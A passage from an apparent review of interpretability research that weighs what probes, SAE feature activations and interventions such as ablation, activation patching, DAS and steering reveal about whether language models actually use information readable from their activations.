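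They also compared the first two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar, and in 13% they had no clear relation. In the rest, one was a more general version of the other or the two covered different parts of the feature's role. For example, one feature activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which makes sense for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Agreement is probably lower among features in general, because the comparison used only descriptions that had passed tests of both activation and effect.

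### Features that never activate

An activation distribution can rule out an effect in one narrow case, when a feature is zero on every input in a set. Removing the feature then cannot change the output on those inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched SAE features to 22 known directions by the angle between them. Even in the better of its two SAEs, two of the 22 matched features had no effect when removed, although their cosine similarity to the known directions was above 0.9999. Checking their activations would have helped, because these features did not activate on the inputs they were supposed to represent.

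A feature that never activates on one dataset may activate on other text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 that a public database lists as "dead" because no text in its dataset activates them. A histogram of any of these features' activations on that dataset would show only a spike at zero. The researchers then wrote prompts based on the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses, and these prompts activated 576 of the features. For 423 of them, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

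### Choosing neurons and features by their activations

Several studies from 2026 chose neurons or features by their activations and then tested whether the choice mattered, with mixed results. The least favourable come from *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026), which looked for neurons specific to English, Chinese and Vietnamese in Meta's LLaMA2-7B. An existing method picks neurons that activate mainly on one language. Le and Li instead used relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides the credit for it among the neurons that contributed. They set each group of neurons to zero, and separately random groups of the same size, then tested the model in the target language.

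| Neurons set to zero | English score | Chinese score | Vietnamese score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Chosen by activation | 45.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Random | 42.5% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Chosen by relevance | 34.8% | 33.1% | 22.3% |

The neurons chosen by activation mattered less than random ones in all three languages, possibly because a random group includes neurons that the model uses for every language. Neurons chosen by relevance mattered more for English and Vietnamese, but for Chinese they also mattered less than random ones. They weren't very specific to one language either, since removing the Vietnamese group lowered the English score to 35.2%, almost as far as removing the English group did. Guessing would score about 25% on these four-option tests, so the starting scores left little room to fall.

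*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for activations. Removing the neurons that activate most strongly on a language selectively harmed that language in seven of nine models, for both English and Chinese. When the study instead ranked neurons by activation times gradient, an estimate of each neuron's effect on the loss, only the Chinese result was reliable. The conclusion about which languages have their own neurons therefore depends on the ranking used.

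Activation statistics also help choose SAE features for steering. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, picked the features whose average activation differed most between examples of wanted and unwanted output. In Llama-2-7B, steering with these features raised the success rate on a sentiment task from 38% to 60%. But the ranking was only a rough guide. When they kept the top 50 features in Gemma 2 and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150, some of the new sets worked better than the original top 100. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also found more of the features behind a model's true-or-false answers when it combined a probe's weights with feature activations.

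The largest effects come from features chosen for being active throughout a task. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied Gemma 2 on four tasks where the prompt supplies the material or the rule, such as copying a word that followed an earlier sequence. They selected the SAE features that were active on at least 90% of the examples the model got right and that met a similar requirement across prompt templates. In one SAE, removing nine such features cut accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though in the weakest case accuracy was 95.7% without the selected features and 98.3% without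 the controls. The controls cannot have matched the selected features perfectly, because any feature that was active as consistently would have been selected.

Hoang and colleagues knew that these features mattered but not what each one did to the output, so they removed the features one at a time in many prompts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Only three of the 239 selected features pushed the logits in roughly the same direction each time. Variation across prompts makes sense for a feature that helps with copying, since copying "apple" and copying "car" must raise different logits. Such a feature has no single gain that applies to every prompt.

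### Perfect separation with a partial effect

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, used a small SAE trained on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small to study the IOI task. Some of its features activated strongly when a particular name was the right answer and weakly when that name was the one to avoid. Ten of these features perfectly separated prompts in which their name was the answer from prompts without the name (AUROC 1). Removing one of them lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its name was the answer, and hardly changed it otherwise. The 0.67 drop is only about 18% of the model's preference for the right name.

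After Munigety removed fifteen such features at once, the model still got 98.4% of the answers right. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways to solve the task, but the experiment gives little support for this. Each feature mainly affects prompts about its own name, so most of the fifteen were irrelevant to any one prompt, and reducing a logit difference of about 3.7 by 0.67 would rarely change the answer.

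Munigety also reports that more selective features had smaller effects (r = −0.56), but with only ten features, that correlation could easily be chance. The selectivity measure is also unstable. It divides a feature's average activation when its name is the answer by its average activation when its name is the one to avoid, and the second average can be close to zero.

When the prompts were reworded, all ten features still separated them perfectly, and their activations were only 10–20% weaker. But the average effect of removing one feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and the effect of removing the "Sid" feature fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A feature's effect can therefore change a lot even when it separates the prompts just as well.

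A unit can also matter to a task even if its activation poorly separates the task's prompts from ordinary ones. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had five models copy a web domain or an IP address from a record in the prompt. In each model, they found a few attention heads whose removal harmed performance on this task. They ranked the individual dimensions of those heads' outputs once by the effect of removing each dimension and once by how well its activation distinguished these prompts from ordinary ones.

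The two rankings agreed on the top dimension in only one of the five models. In another, the dimension with the largest effect had an AUROC of 0.665, although the whole head separated the prompts perfectly. Some disagreement is expected because one ranking concerns the probability of the right answer and the other concerns the type of prompt. Several dimensions may also carry the same information, so removing one does little. Even the separation along a single dimension was unreliable. On records from an independent source, single-dimension detectors did worse than chance in three of the five models, while whole-head detectors kept an AUROC of at least 0.971.

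## How often is information that can be read from activations left unused?

Nobody knows how often information that can be read from activations goes unused. Researchers have found unused information in several kinds of network, but they did not choose their tasks, models and layers at random. Many were looking for a gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output, and such a gap is easier to publish because it is surprising. Their studies therefore show that these gaps exist, but we can't use them to estimate how common the gaps are. We can still compare cases where the information a probe reads affects the output with cases where it doesn't.

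Most of this evidence comes from trained probes. A probe can combine all the numbers in an activation, so it can find information that no single neuron or feature shows clearly. This also makes it easy for a probe to succeed.

### Two early tests

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only the pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, about 70,000 of the original 393,000. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large random sample of pairs. If networks kept only the information their task required, a probe should have found less information about tense in the networks trained on past-tense pairs.

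The probes were almost equally accurate after either kind of training. In one network, a probe recognised the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. In twelve comparisons across four networks, the largest gap in accuracy was 2.6 percentage points.

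Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to 61–64%, but it was about the same after both kinds of training. In a separate test, networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe's accuracy at detecting the "c" was well above chance, though lower in smaller networks.

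These networks either added up word vectors or read the sentence one word at a time, and none was a transformer. Ravichander and colleagues showed that the task didn't need tense, but they didn't intervene on the activations, so they didn't show that tense had no effect. Training only on past-tense sentences neither rewards a network for using tense nor penalizes it, so the network's answers might change if the tense did.

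In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues measured how removing a property from BERT's activations affected its predictions. BERT is a Google transformer trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations, then projected the activations onto the classifier's nullspace to remove the directions it used. They repeated this with new classifiers until one could barely beat guessing. They then tested how well BERT could still predict words, and compared the result with removing the same number of random directions.

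The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, where the activations have 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words.

| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
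| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing any of the first four properties did more damage than removing random directions. The evidence is weak for grammatical relations, because removing them meant removing 738 of 768 directions, which destroys nearly everything whichever directions are chosen. Removing the phrase boundaries did no damage, although a probe could recover them about 84% of the time.

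Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't track importance, since the rank correlation between the two was close to zero. But raw accuracy isn't comparable across these properties, because guessing gives 86% for named entities and only 11% for grammatical relations. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats guessing, the correlation with the loss of word accuracy is about 0.77. Neither correlation is strong evidence, as there are only six properties and the number of directions removed varies widely between them. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because the probe clearly beat guessing on them and removing them had no effect.

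Even that result depends on the setting. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so the task was close to copying. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than the drop from random removal. Removing phrase boundaries from certain middle layers did more damage. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and merely retain them at the end.

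### Brackets

It is hard to say which quantities a model should compute when it processes ordinary language. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by training small transformers on tasks with a known solution.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket and match its type. The nesting also defines a depth, which is the number of brackets currently open, and a distance, which is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms.

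The models had two layers with one attention head each, and activations of up to 64 dimensions. The second layer's head put about 98% of its attention on the correct opening bracket. Blocking this connection lowered accuracy on distant bracket pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a probe for distance and removed the subspace it used. The table compares this with removing random subspaces of the same rank (number of dimensions).

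| Dimensions removed (of 64) | Accuracy lost, distance subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

A random subspace overlaps a little with every direction the model needs, including those for the type of bracket. Removing the distance subspace did less harm than removing a random one, so its leading directions must overlap very little with whatever determines the answer at this point. The losses at 16 and 32 dimensions varied widely, with standard deviations of about 45 points for the distance subspace. The comparison also matches the subspaces only by number of dimensions, not by how much of the activation each removal takes away.

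Distance is a fairly weak example of readable information, though, because the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, and their errors were larger than if it had always predicted the average. Depth was easier to read (a correlation of 0.67), and removing it also had little effect. But the score measures only whether the model closes distant brackets correctly. Depth would matter more for predicting when a string can end, since that is possible only when no bracket is open.

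Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the output of the last block, after the attention head has already retrieved the opening bracket, so removing distance there cannot affect the retrieval. In an appendix, they instead removed the corresponding directions from the queries and keys, the vectors from which the head computes its attention weights. Attention to the correct bracket then fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from a starting value near 1. They conclude that the head probably does use this information. However, they give no random comparison for this test, and removing 8 to 32 dimensions could do considerable damage in such a small model. The study's main result is that the model doesn't use these directions after the retrieval, which doesn't prove that it ignores depth and distance altogether.

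### Base digits

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, ran a more precise test. They trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. D is the position of the digit, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 200, B = 16 and D = 1, a person would compute 16¹ = 16, then 200/16 = 12.5, round down to 12, and take the remainder, which is again 12. Three separately trained models answered 99.8% of the test questions correctly, on combinations of N and B that they had not seen.

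Linear probes found these intermediate steps in plausible places. At the token for D, which comes last in the question, a probe recovered B^D almost perfectly in the first layer and the quotient N/B^D two layers later (R² = 0.96). The final answer became readable late in the network, at the positions that produce it. A researcher with only these results could reasonably conclude that the model follows the formula.

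Darade and Thorat checked this by replacing only what the output positions receive from the D token through attention, using a second question that differed in N, B or D. For example, if N is 100 instead of 200, the quotient at the second question's D token is 6.25, so the answer should change from 12 to 6 if the output positions use the quotient. Changing N never changed the answer, and neither did changing B. When the second question differed in D, the model gave that question's answer 99.8% of the time.

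The output positions therefore receive the value of D from this token, not the quotient that a probe can find there. A search for the attention connections that matter similarly found that N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes. The connections it kept, about a fifth of the candidates, were enough for 93.4% accuracy.

The quotient's presence may have a simple explanation. Probes could already recover it fairly well from untrained networks, and training closed at most a third of the remaining gap to perfect recovery at the D token. A network with random weights mixes its inputs in many ways, and a linear probe can often find a useful combination among them. Darade and Thorat also point out that a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If the output positions learn to combine N, B and D, similar combinations may appear at the D token as a by-product.

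This is a strong case of readable but unused information, because the test targets one connection and the three kinds of change have different predicted answers. But Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens at the output positions. The model may well compute the quotient there, so the result rules out only one route by which the model could apply the formula.

### Truth

Language models' representations of truth are the best-known case in which a readable direction also affects the output. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models on simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". To find which activations affect the model's verdict, they first gave it two labelled examples followed by this false statement to label. They then patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position and one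 layer at a time, and recorded how far the verdict moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

Three groups of activations had a large effect: those at the name of the city, those at the end of the statement, including its full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark interpreted the second group as representing whether the whole statement is true, and they looked for truth directions only there. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated clearly along the main directions of variation in the layer 15 activations at the full stop.

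Even when activations cleanly separate true from false statements in one dataset, the separation could come from something other than truth. For example, true statements usually contain more probable words. To distinguish truth from probability, Marks and Tegmark added negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 for negated statements about cities, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary ones.

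A direction that separates true from false statements can be specific to one kind of statement. In layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for statements about cities was nearly orthogonal to the direction for their negations. In the same model, true and false statements that one number is larger than another separated in the opposite direction from statements that it is smaller, though in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds separated in the same direction. A probe trained on only one kind of comparison in the smaller model would therefore do well on comparisons of that kind without identifying a general truth direction.

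Marks and Tegmark made a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by shifting its activations along certain directions. They compared several ways of finding these directions. Logistic regression, the usual method, finds the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. A simpler method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting probes classified statements about equally well, but the simpler method's directions had a larger effect on the model's output.

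The two methods differ in the same way as Haufe and colleagues' patterns and filters, and the difference matters when someone moves an activation along the direction a method finds. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) or (−1, 0) to an activation, and an unrelated feature adds (1.8, 2.4) or (−1.8, −2.4). The difference between the averages points along (1, 0). The best classifier points along (0.8, −0.6), which cancels the other feature. Moving an activation one unit along the first direction changes only truth. Moving it one unit along the second changes truth by 1.25 times the amount that truth adds to a true statement's activation, but also shifts the unrelated feature by a quarter of its usual size in the negative direction. If later layers use that feature, the shift could spoil the intervention.

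But the classifier's direction, (0.8, −0.6), has the highest gain if the later layers, like the classifier, are unaffected by the unrelated feature. Accuracy can't distinguish these situations, and in LLaMA-2 an intervention was needed to do so.

### Which parts of a truth probe matter

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a truth direction that does affect the output and divides it into smaller parts. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". Their probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked an SAE's 16,384 features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to the feature.

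Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one. The table shows how often removing various things from the model's activations changed its answer.

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
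| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

A larger set of 54 features high in both rankings changed 27% of the answers. The paper's summary compares this rate, its highest, with 6% for features high only in the probe ranking and 1% for random features, but those two rates come from sets of 16. At equal size, the features high in both rankings had about twice the effect of the probe-only ones. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the rates were 12.2% and 8.5%, respectively.

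The model does use what the probe found, although the title could suggest otherwise. Removing the probe's direction changed more answers than removing most of the sets of 16 features. Choosing features by how well they aligned with the probe failed, since a feature can align well and still be nearly always inactive, which usually leaves nothing to remove. Ranking features by sensitivity has the same weakness, which may be why it did no better by itself. When the researchers also took activations into account, removing 16 features had almost the same effect as removing the whole direction.

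In one run, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The removal made the model more inclined to say "False", regardless of the facts.

### Chameleon and BAGEL

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, compared probes with interventions in models that handle both text and images. They asked whether such models use something learned from images even when the input is only text. For each model, they subtracted the average image representation from the average text representation, then removed the resulting direction from the activations while the model worked on written tasks.

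In layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, a model from Meta, removing the text-image direction lowered accuracy on a task about following walking directions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. Zhang and colleagues measure how selectively the removal harms spatial tasks by the difference between these two changes, here 33.2 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. In a separate test on the first eight layers together, they matched the amount of activation each removal took away, and the text-image direction still scored 15.2 points, compared with an average of −1.9 for random directions.

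ByteDance's BAGEL represents images one way when interpreting them and another when generating them, so it has two such directions. Removing half of the activation's component along the generation direction gave a selective effect of 16.8 points. The same removal along the understanding direction gave −10.9 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Removing up to 32 dimensions from the understanding representation didn't produce a selective effect either. The contrast therefore appears within BAGEL as well as between the two models.

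A probe would not have predicted these results. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the projection onto each direction could separate the walking task from the logic task. In layer 5 of Chameleon, accuracy was 100%, but at most about one standard deviation above that of random directions, because the two tasks use such different words that nearly any direction separates them. For BAGEL's understanding direction, accuracy was only 73%, but 2.65 standard deviations above that of random directions. If we judged the directions by how far their accuracy exceeded that of random ones, we would choose the one in BAGEL, which had no selective effect.

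A probe that used the whole activation was no more helpful, because it distinguished the two tasks almost perfectly in every layer tested in both models. To rule out differences in vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues also probed the walking task alone, predicting from the activations whether the walker ended up ahead of or behind the start. Accuracy was 84% in Chameleon and 83% in BAGEL's understanding path, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. Both models' activations therefore contain some information about the walker's position, to a similar degree.

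The understanding direction in BAGEL can still have an effect despite the failure, because the score is a difference between two kinds of task and is also low when a removal harms both. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 dimensions from the understanding side, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on the spatial tasks and by 32.3 on the others. They conclude that the spatial information there is entangled with more general abilities, which is different from the model leaving it unused. The generation direction isn't purely spatial either, since removing half of it lowered BAGEL's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 53.6 points.

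A negative result can also come from a poor estimate of the direction. In the larger Chameleon-30B, the direction had no selective effect when Zhang and colleagues computed it from the model's table of token vectors or from made-up image tokens. When they recomputed it from activations on real images, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to 0.6 with the old one, and removing it from the middle layers had a selective effect of 33.2 points.

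### Does information become readable before it has an effect?

A model may represent a property before it learns to use it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for such a delay in Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints from many points in training. Xun tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, Xun trained a probe for the correct answer on four kinds of short task. Xun then added a unit vector in the probe's direction to the activations and compared the change in the answer's score with the changes caused by random vectors of the same length.

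The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model from the first checkpoint on. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training. The steering effect was within two standard deviations of the random effects in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint. Four of the other five effects went the wrong way, all within the first 2,000 steps. We would expect about two effects outside that range by chance, so these five may not mean much.

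This is good evidence that an accurate probe can fail to give a useful steering direction. The evidence for a delay is weaker. The information was already readable at the first checkpoint, and the direction had no lasting positive effect at any later one, so Xun never saw either property appear. A test at step 0 would have been valuable, because probes in the base-digit study could already read much of their target information from untrained networks. Xun had also preregistered two hypotheses about when control over the output would appear, and the results did not clearly support either. A smaller replication on another model family gave results in the same direction, but under the rules set in advance it could count only as weak evidence.

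There are also reasons to be careful with the steering result. The direction came from logistic regression, which in LLaMA-2 did worse than a simple difference between averages. The steering vector's length was fixed, while the typical size of the activations' component along the probe direction grew from 0.04 to 2.2 during training in the largest model. The same push was about 26 times the usual size at the start of training and less than half the usual size at the end. Xun reports that other strengths made no difference, which counts against the push having been too weak. In the two largest models, however, the measurement noise was about 0.03 logits, and the largest average effect anywhere in the study was 0.016, so a small but consistent effect could have gone unnoticed there.

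*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) appears to find the opposite order. The study followed twelve properties, such as part of speech, through the training of two Pythia models. It measured the sensitivity of the model's prediction error to each property as how much of the error's gradient lay in the subspace that a probe used for that property, minus the same measure for a probe trained on arbitrary labels. Sensitivity first peaked before the probe improved fastest for eleven of the twelve properties in the 410-million-parameter model and for nine in the 1-billion-parameter one.

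The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Xun averaged the change in the score of the correct answer, so increases on some prompts could cancel decreases on others. The gradient measure adds up squared values, which can't cancel. It also describes only very small changes to the activations, and its creators warn that it is not evidence that the model uses a property. The order also depends on how the peak is defined. When the measure's creators used the point at which half of the total sensitivity had accumulated, that point came first for only four of the twelve properties in each model. So far, there is no reliable general rule about which comes first.

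### What separates agreement from disagreement

Probe accuracy doesn't distinguish information the model uses from information it leaves unused. Probes recovered the quotient very accurately in the base-digit models, but the output positions didn't receive it from the activations the probes read. Comparing a probe with random directions didn't help make this distinction in Chameleon and BAGEL. An untrained network is also a useful comparison because it shows how much a probe can read before the model has learned anything. But training can also make a property more readable at a place where nothing uses it.

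The point at which researchers intervene seems to matter more. A model can use information in one place and still carry it in another, where it no longer matters. This fits the results for BERT, where phrase boundaries had more effect in some middle layers than in the last one, and for the bracket models, where removing the directions from the queries and keys disrupted the attention but removing them afterwards did little. It is therefore usually too broad to conclude that a model doesn't use some information. Darade and Thorat established the narrower, safer claim that certain positions don't receive the quotient through a certain connection.

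Agreement may also be more likely when the property is close to the answer. If someone asks a model whether a statement is true, something that represents its truth has to affect the verdict, whereas the model doesn't have to use phrase boundaries in its last layer. But the choice of score could produce the same pattern, because a true-or-false verdict is where an effect of a truth direction would appear. The text-image direction in Chameleon also doesn't fit the closeness explanation well, since it has no obvious connection with the answers to the walking task.

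Zhang and colleagues suggest that the geometry of these directions helps explain the results. BAGEL's understanding direction was closely aligned with the direction along which activations vary most (a cosine similarity above 0.85), so removing it disturbs many things at once. The generation direction was less aligned, at about 0.42. Variance was again a poor guide to importance, since the text-image direction in layer 5 of Chameleon mattered but accounted for only 0.14% of the variation. These measures come from a handful of models, and Zhang and colleagues proposed them after seeing where the interventions worked.

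Some of the difference probably comes from how hard researchers looked for an effect. Marks and Tegmark used patching to find influential activations before they looked for a truth direction. Zhang and colleagues scanned blocks and layers for the place where a removal had the largest selective effect. Xun chose the site and direction by a rule fixed in advance, and most of those interventions did nothing. Searching for effects will find more of them than testing one direction at one place, even if the models are equally likely to use what a probe can read.

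## Do interventions settle what distributions cannot?

Interventions settle only part of what distributions cannot. An intervention measures an effect directly, which no activation distribution can do, but only for one change, at one place, on one set of inputs. Researchers usually want to draw the broader conclusion that the model itself uses a direction to carry a particular piece of information. A large effect doesn't support that conclusion if the model never makes such a change in normal operation, if the intervention also alters other information, or if the effect comes from only some of the inputs.

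### States the model never enters

Patching part of an activation combines numbers from two inputs, and there may be no single input that produces the combination. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and real inputs can produce every point within 1 of the origin but none farther away. Patching the first number from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that some patch of this kind will leave the region real inputs can produce unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

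They also measured such departures for three common methods: adding the difference between two groups' average activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and using a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch. With all three, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. Some experiments deliberately move activations further, multiplying a feature's value by as much as 15.

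When a patch moves an activation outside its usual distribution, whether the departure matters depends on what later layers do with it. It makes no difference to the output if it lies entirely in the next matrix's nullspace, or if later layers use only the sign of a number and the patch replaces 2 with 7. Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless for claims about the output, although they could still invalidate a claim about an intermediate step.

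A harmful departure makes the patch work through a part of the network that real inputs leave inactive. In their example, an activation of four numbers feeds three hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units sum to a positive number, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The patch adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activations.

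| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B activation, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B activation, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first case, the whole sum comes from u₃, which is zero on every natural activation. The patch still looks like a complete success because it moves both activations into class A.

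Such a patch can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. An extended version of the network adds a third class, C, with score u₃ + c − 1, where c comes from the context. The first patched activation produces class C once c exceeds 0.75, but no natural activation does so unless c exceeds 1.25. Someone who tested the patch only with small values of c would see a clean switch from B to A.

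To show that the departure caused the effect, Grant and colleagues moved the patched activations to the nearest point between the two natural class A activations, and the effect disappeared. This test is less convincing than it seems, because the network wouldn't assign that point to class A either. The point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A activations, and its sum is also zero. The test could therefore reject a valid patch.

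The remedy they tried has a similar weakness. They trained DAS with a penalty on the distance between each patched activation and the average of natural activations with the properties the patch should produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model based on Llama, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, they trained with only a version of the penalty, without rewarding any effect on the output. This reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting subspaces also worked better on groups of classes left out of training.

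These are good results, but an average may be a poor target when a class contains distinct kinds of activation, as class A does above. Grant and colleagues also warn that a smaller departure doesn't guarantee that the patch avoids inactive pathways.

### When one direction has more effect than the whole activation

A learned direction can also change the output more than the model would. To detect this, Tanyel and Ayvaz compare each learned direction with whole-state patching, which replaces the entire residual stream vector at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect can't come from an optimiser. After the last layer, the next-token prediction depends only on the vector at the final position, so replacing that vector has the same effect on the prediction as changing the whole prompt. They call this the total effect.

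A part can exceed the whole because, for small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to that of the whole, and the other parts may push the output back. How large can the excess be? Let θ be the angle between the gradient w and the difference Δ between the two activations. Take a direction d in their plane, at an angle φ from Δ towards w. Its effect is

(w·d)(d·Δ) = |w||Δ| cos(θ − φ) cos φ

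This is largest when φ = θ/2, halfway between the two. The whole activation's effect is |w||Δ| cos θ, so when this is positive, the best direction exceeds it by a factor of

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The factor is 1 when w and Δ point the same way and grows without limit as the angle between them approaches 90 degrees. In the toy network that copies its input, Δ lies along (1, 0, 1) and w is (0, 2, 1), so the angle is about 72 degrees and the factor is about 2.1. Patching from 5 into 1 along the best direction, roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), gives an output of 9.3, although the network's own output for 5 is 5. A method that rewards larger outputs would still choose this direction over the correct one. At exactly 90 degrees, replacing the whole activation doesn't change the output, but patching along the direction halfway between w and Δ still does. If activations on real inputs also don't vary along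 w, this is the combination of a disconnected and a dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues described.

In trained models the angle is usually large. At the final position after the last layer, its median was 79.7 degrees on tasks with only two possible answers, which gives a factor of about 3.3. The usual objective for DAS, cross-entropy, rewards any further increase in the probability of the intended answer, so it favours directions whose effect exceeds the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at this position in 14 models, using 90 tasks. They established that some direction could exceed the total effect in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of these. Over all combinations, the median effect of DAS with cross-entropy was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total, depending on the model. When they changed only the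 objective, to squared error relative to the total effect, the median distance from the total was 3%.

A method trained to reach a target value can be expected to get close to it. But the same model, data and starting directions allow either result, so the size of a learned effect is weak evidence about the model. Benchmarks that rank methods by effect size therefore favour methods trained to produce large effects. On one such benchmark, CausalGym, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching. The excess isn't universal, since on IOI prompts with twenty names no single direction reached even the total effect.

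Inside the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places in six small models. In one example, a film review includes the words "I cherished it". In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the whole vector at "cherished" had 9% of the total effect on the model's verdict about the film, while patching one learned direction there had 86%. When they held the attention weights fixed, the direction's effect also fell to about 9%, so the patch had worked mainly by changing how much later positions attended to the word.

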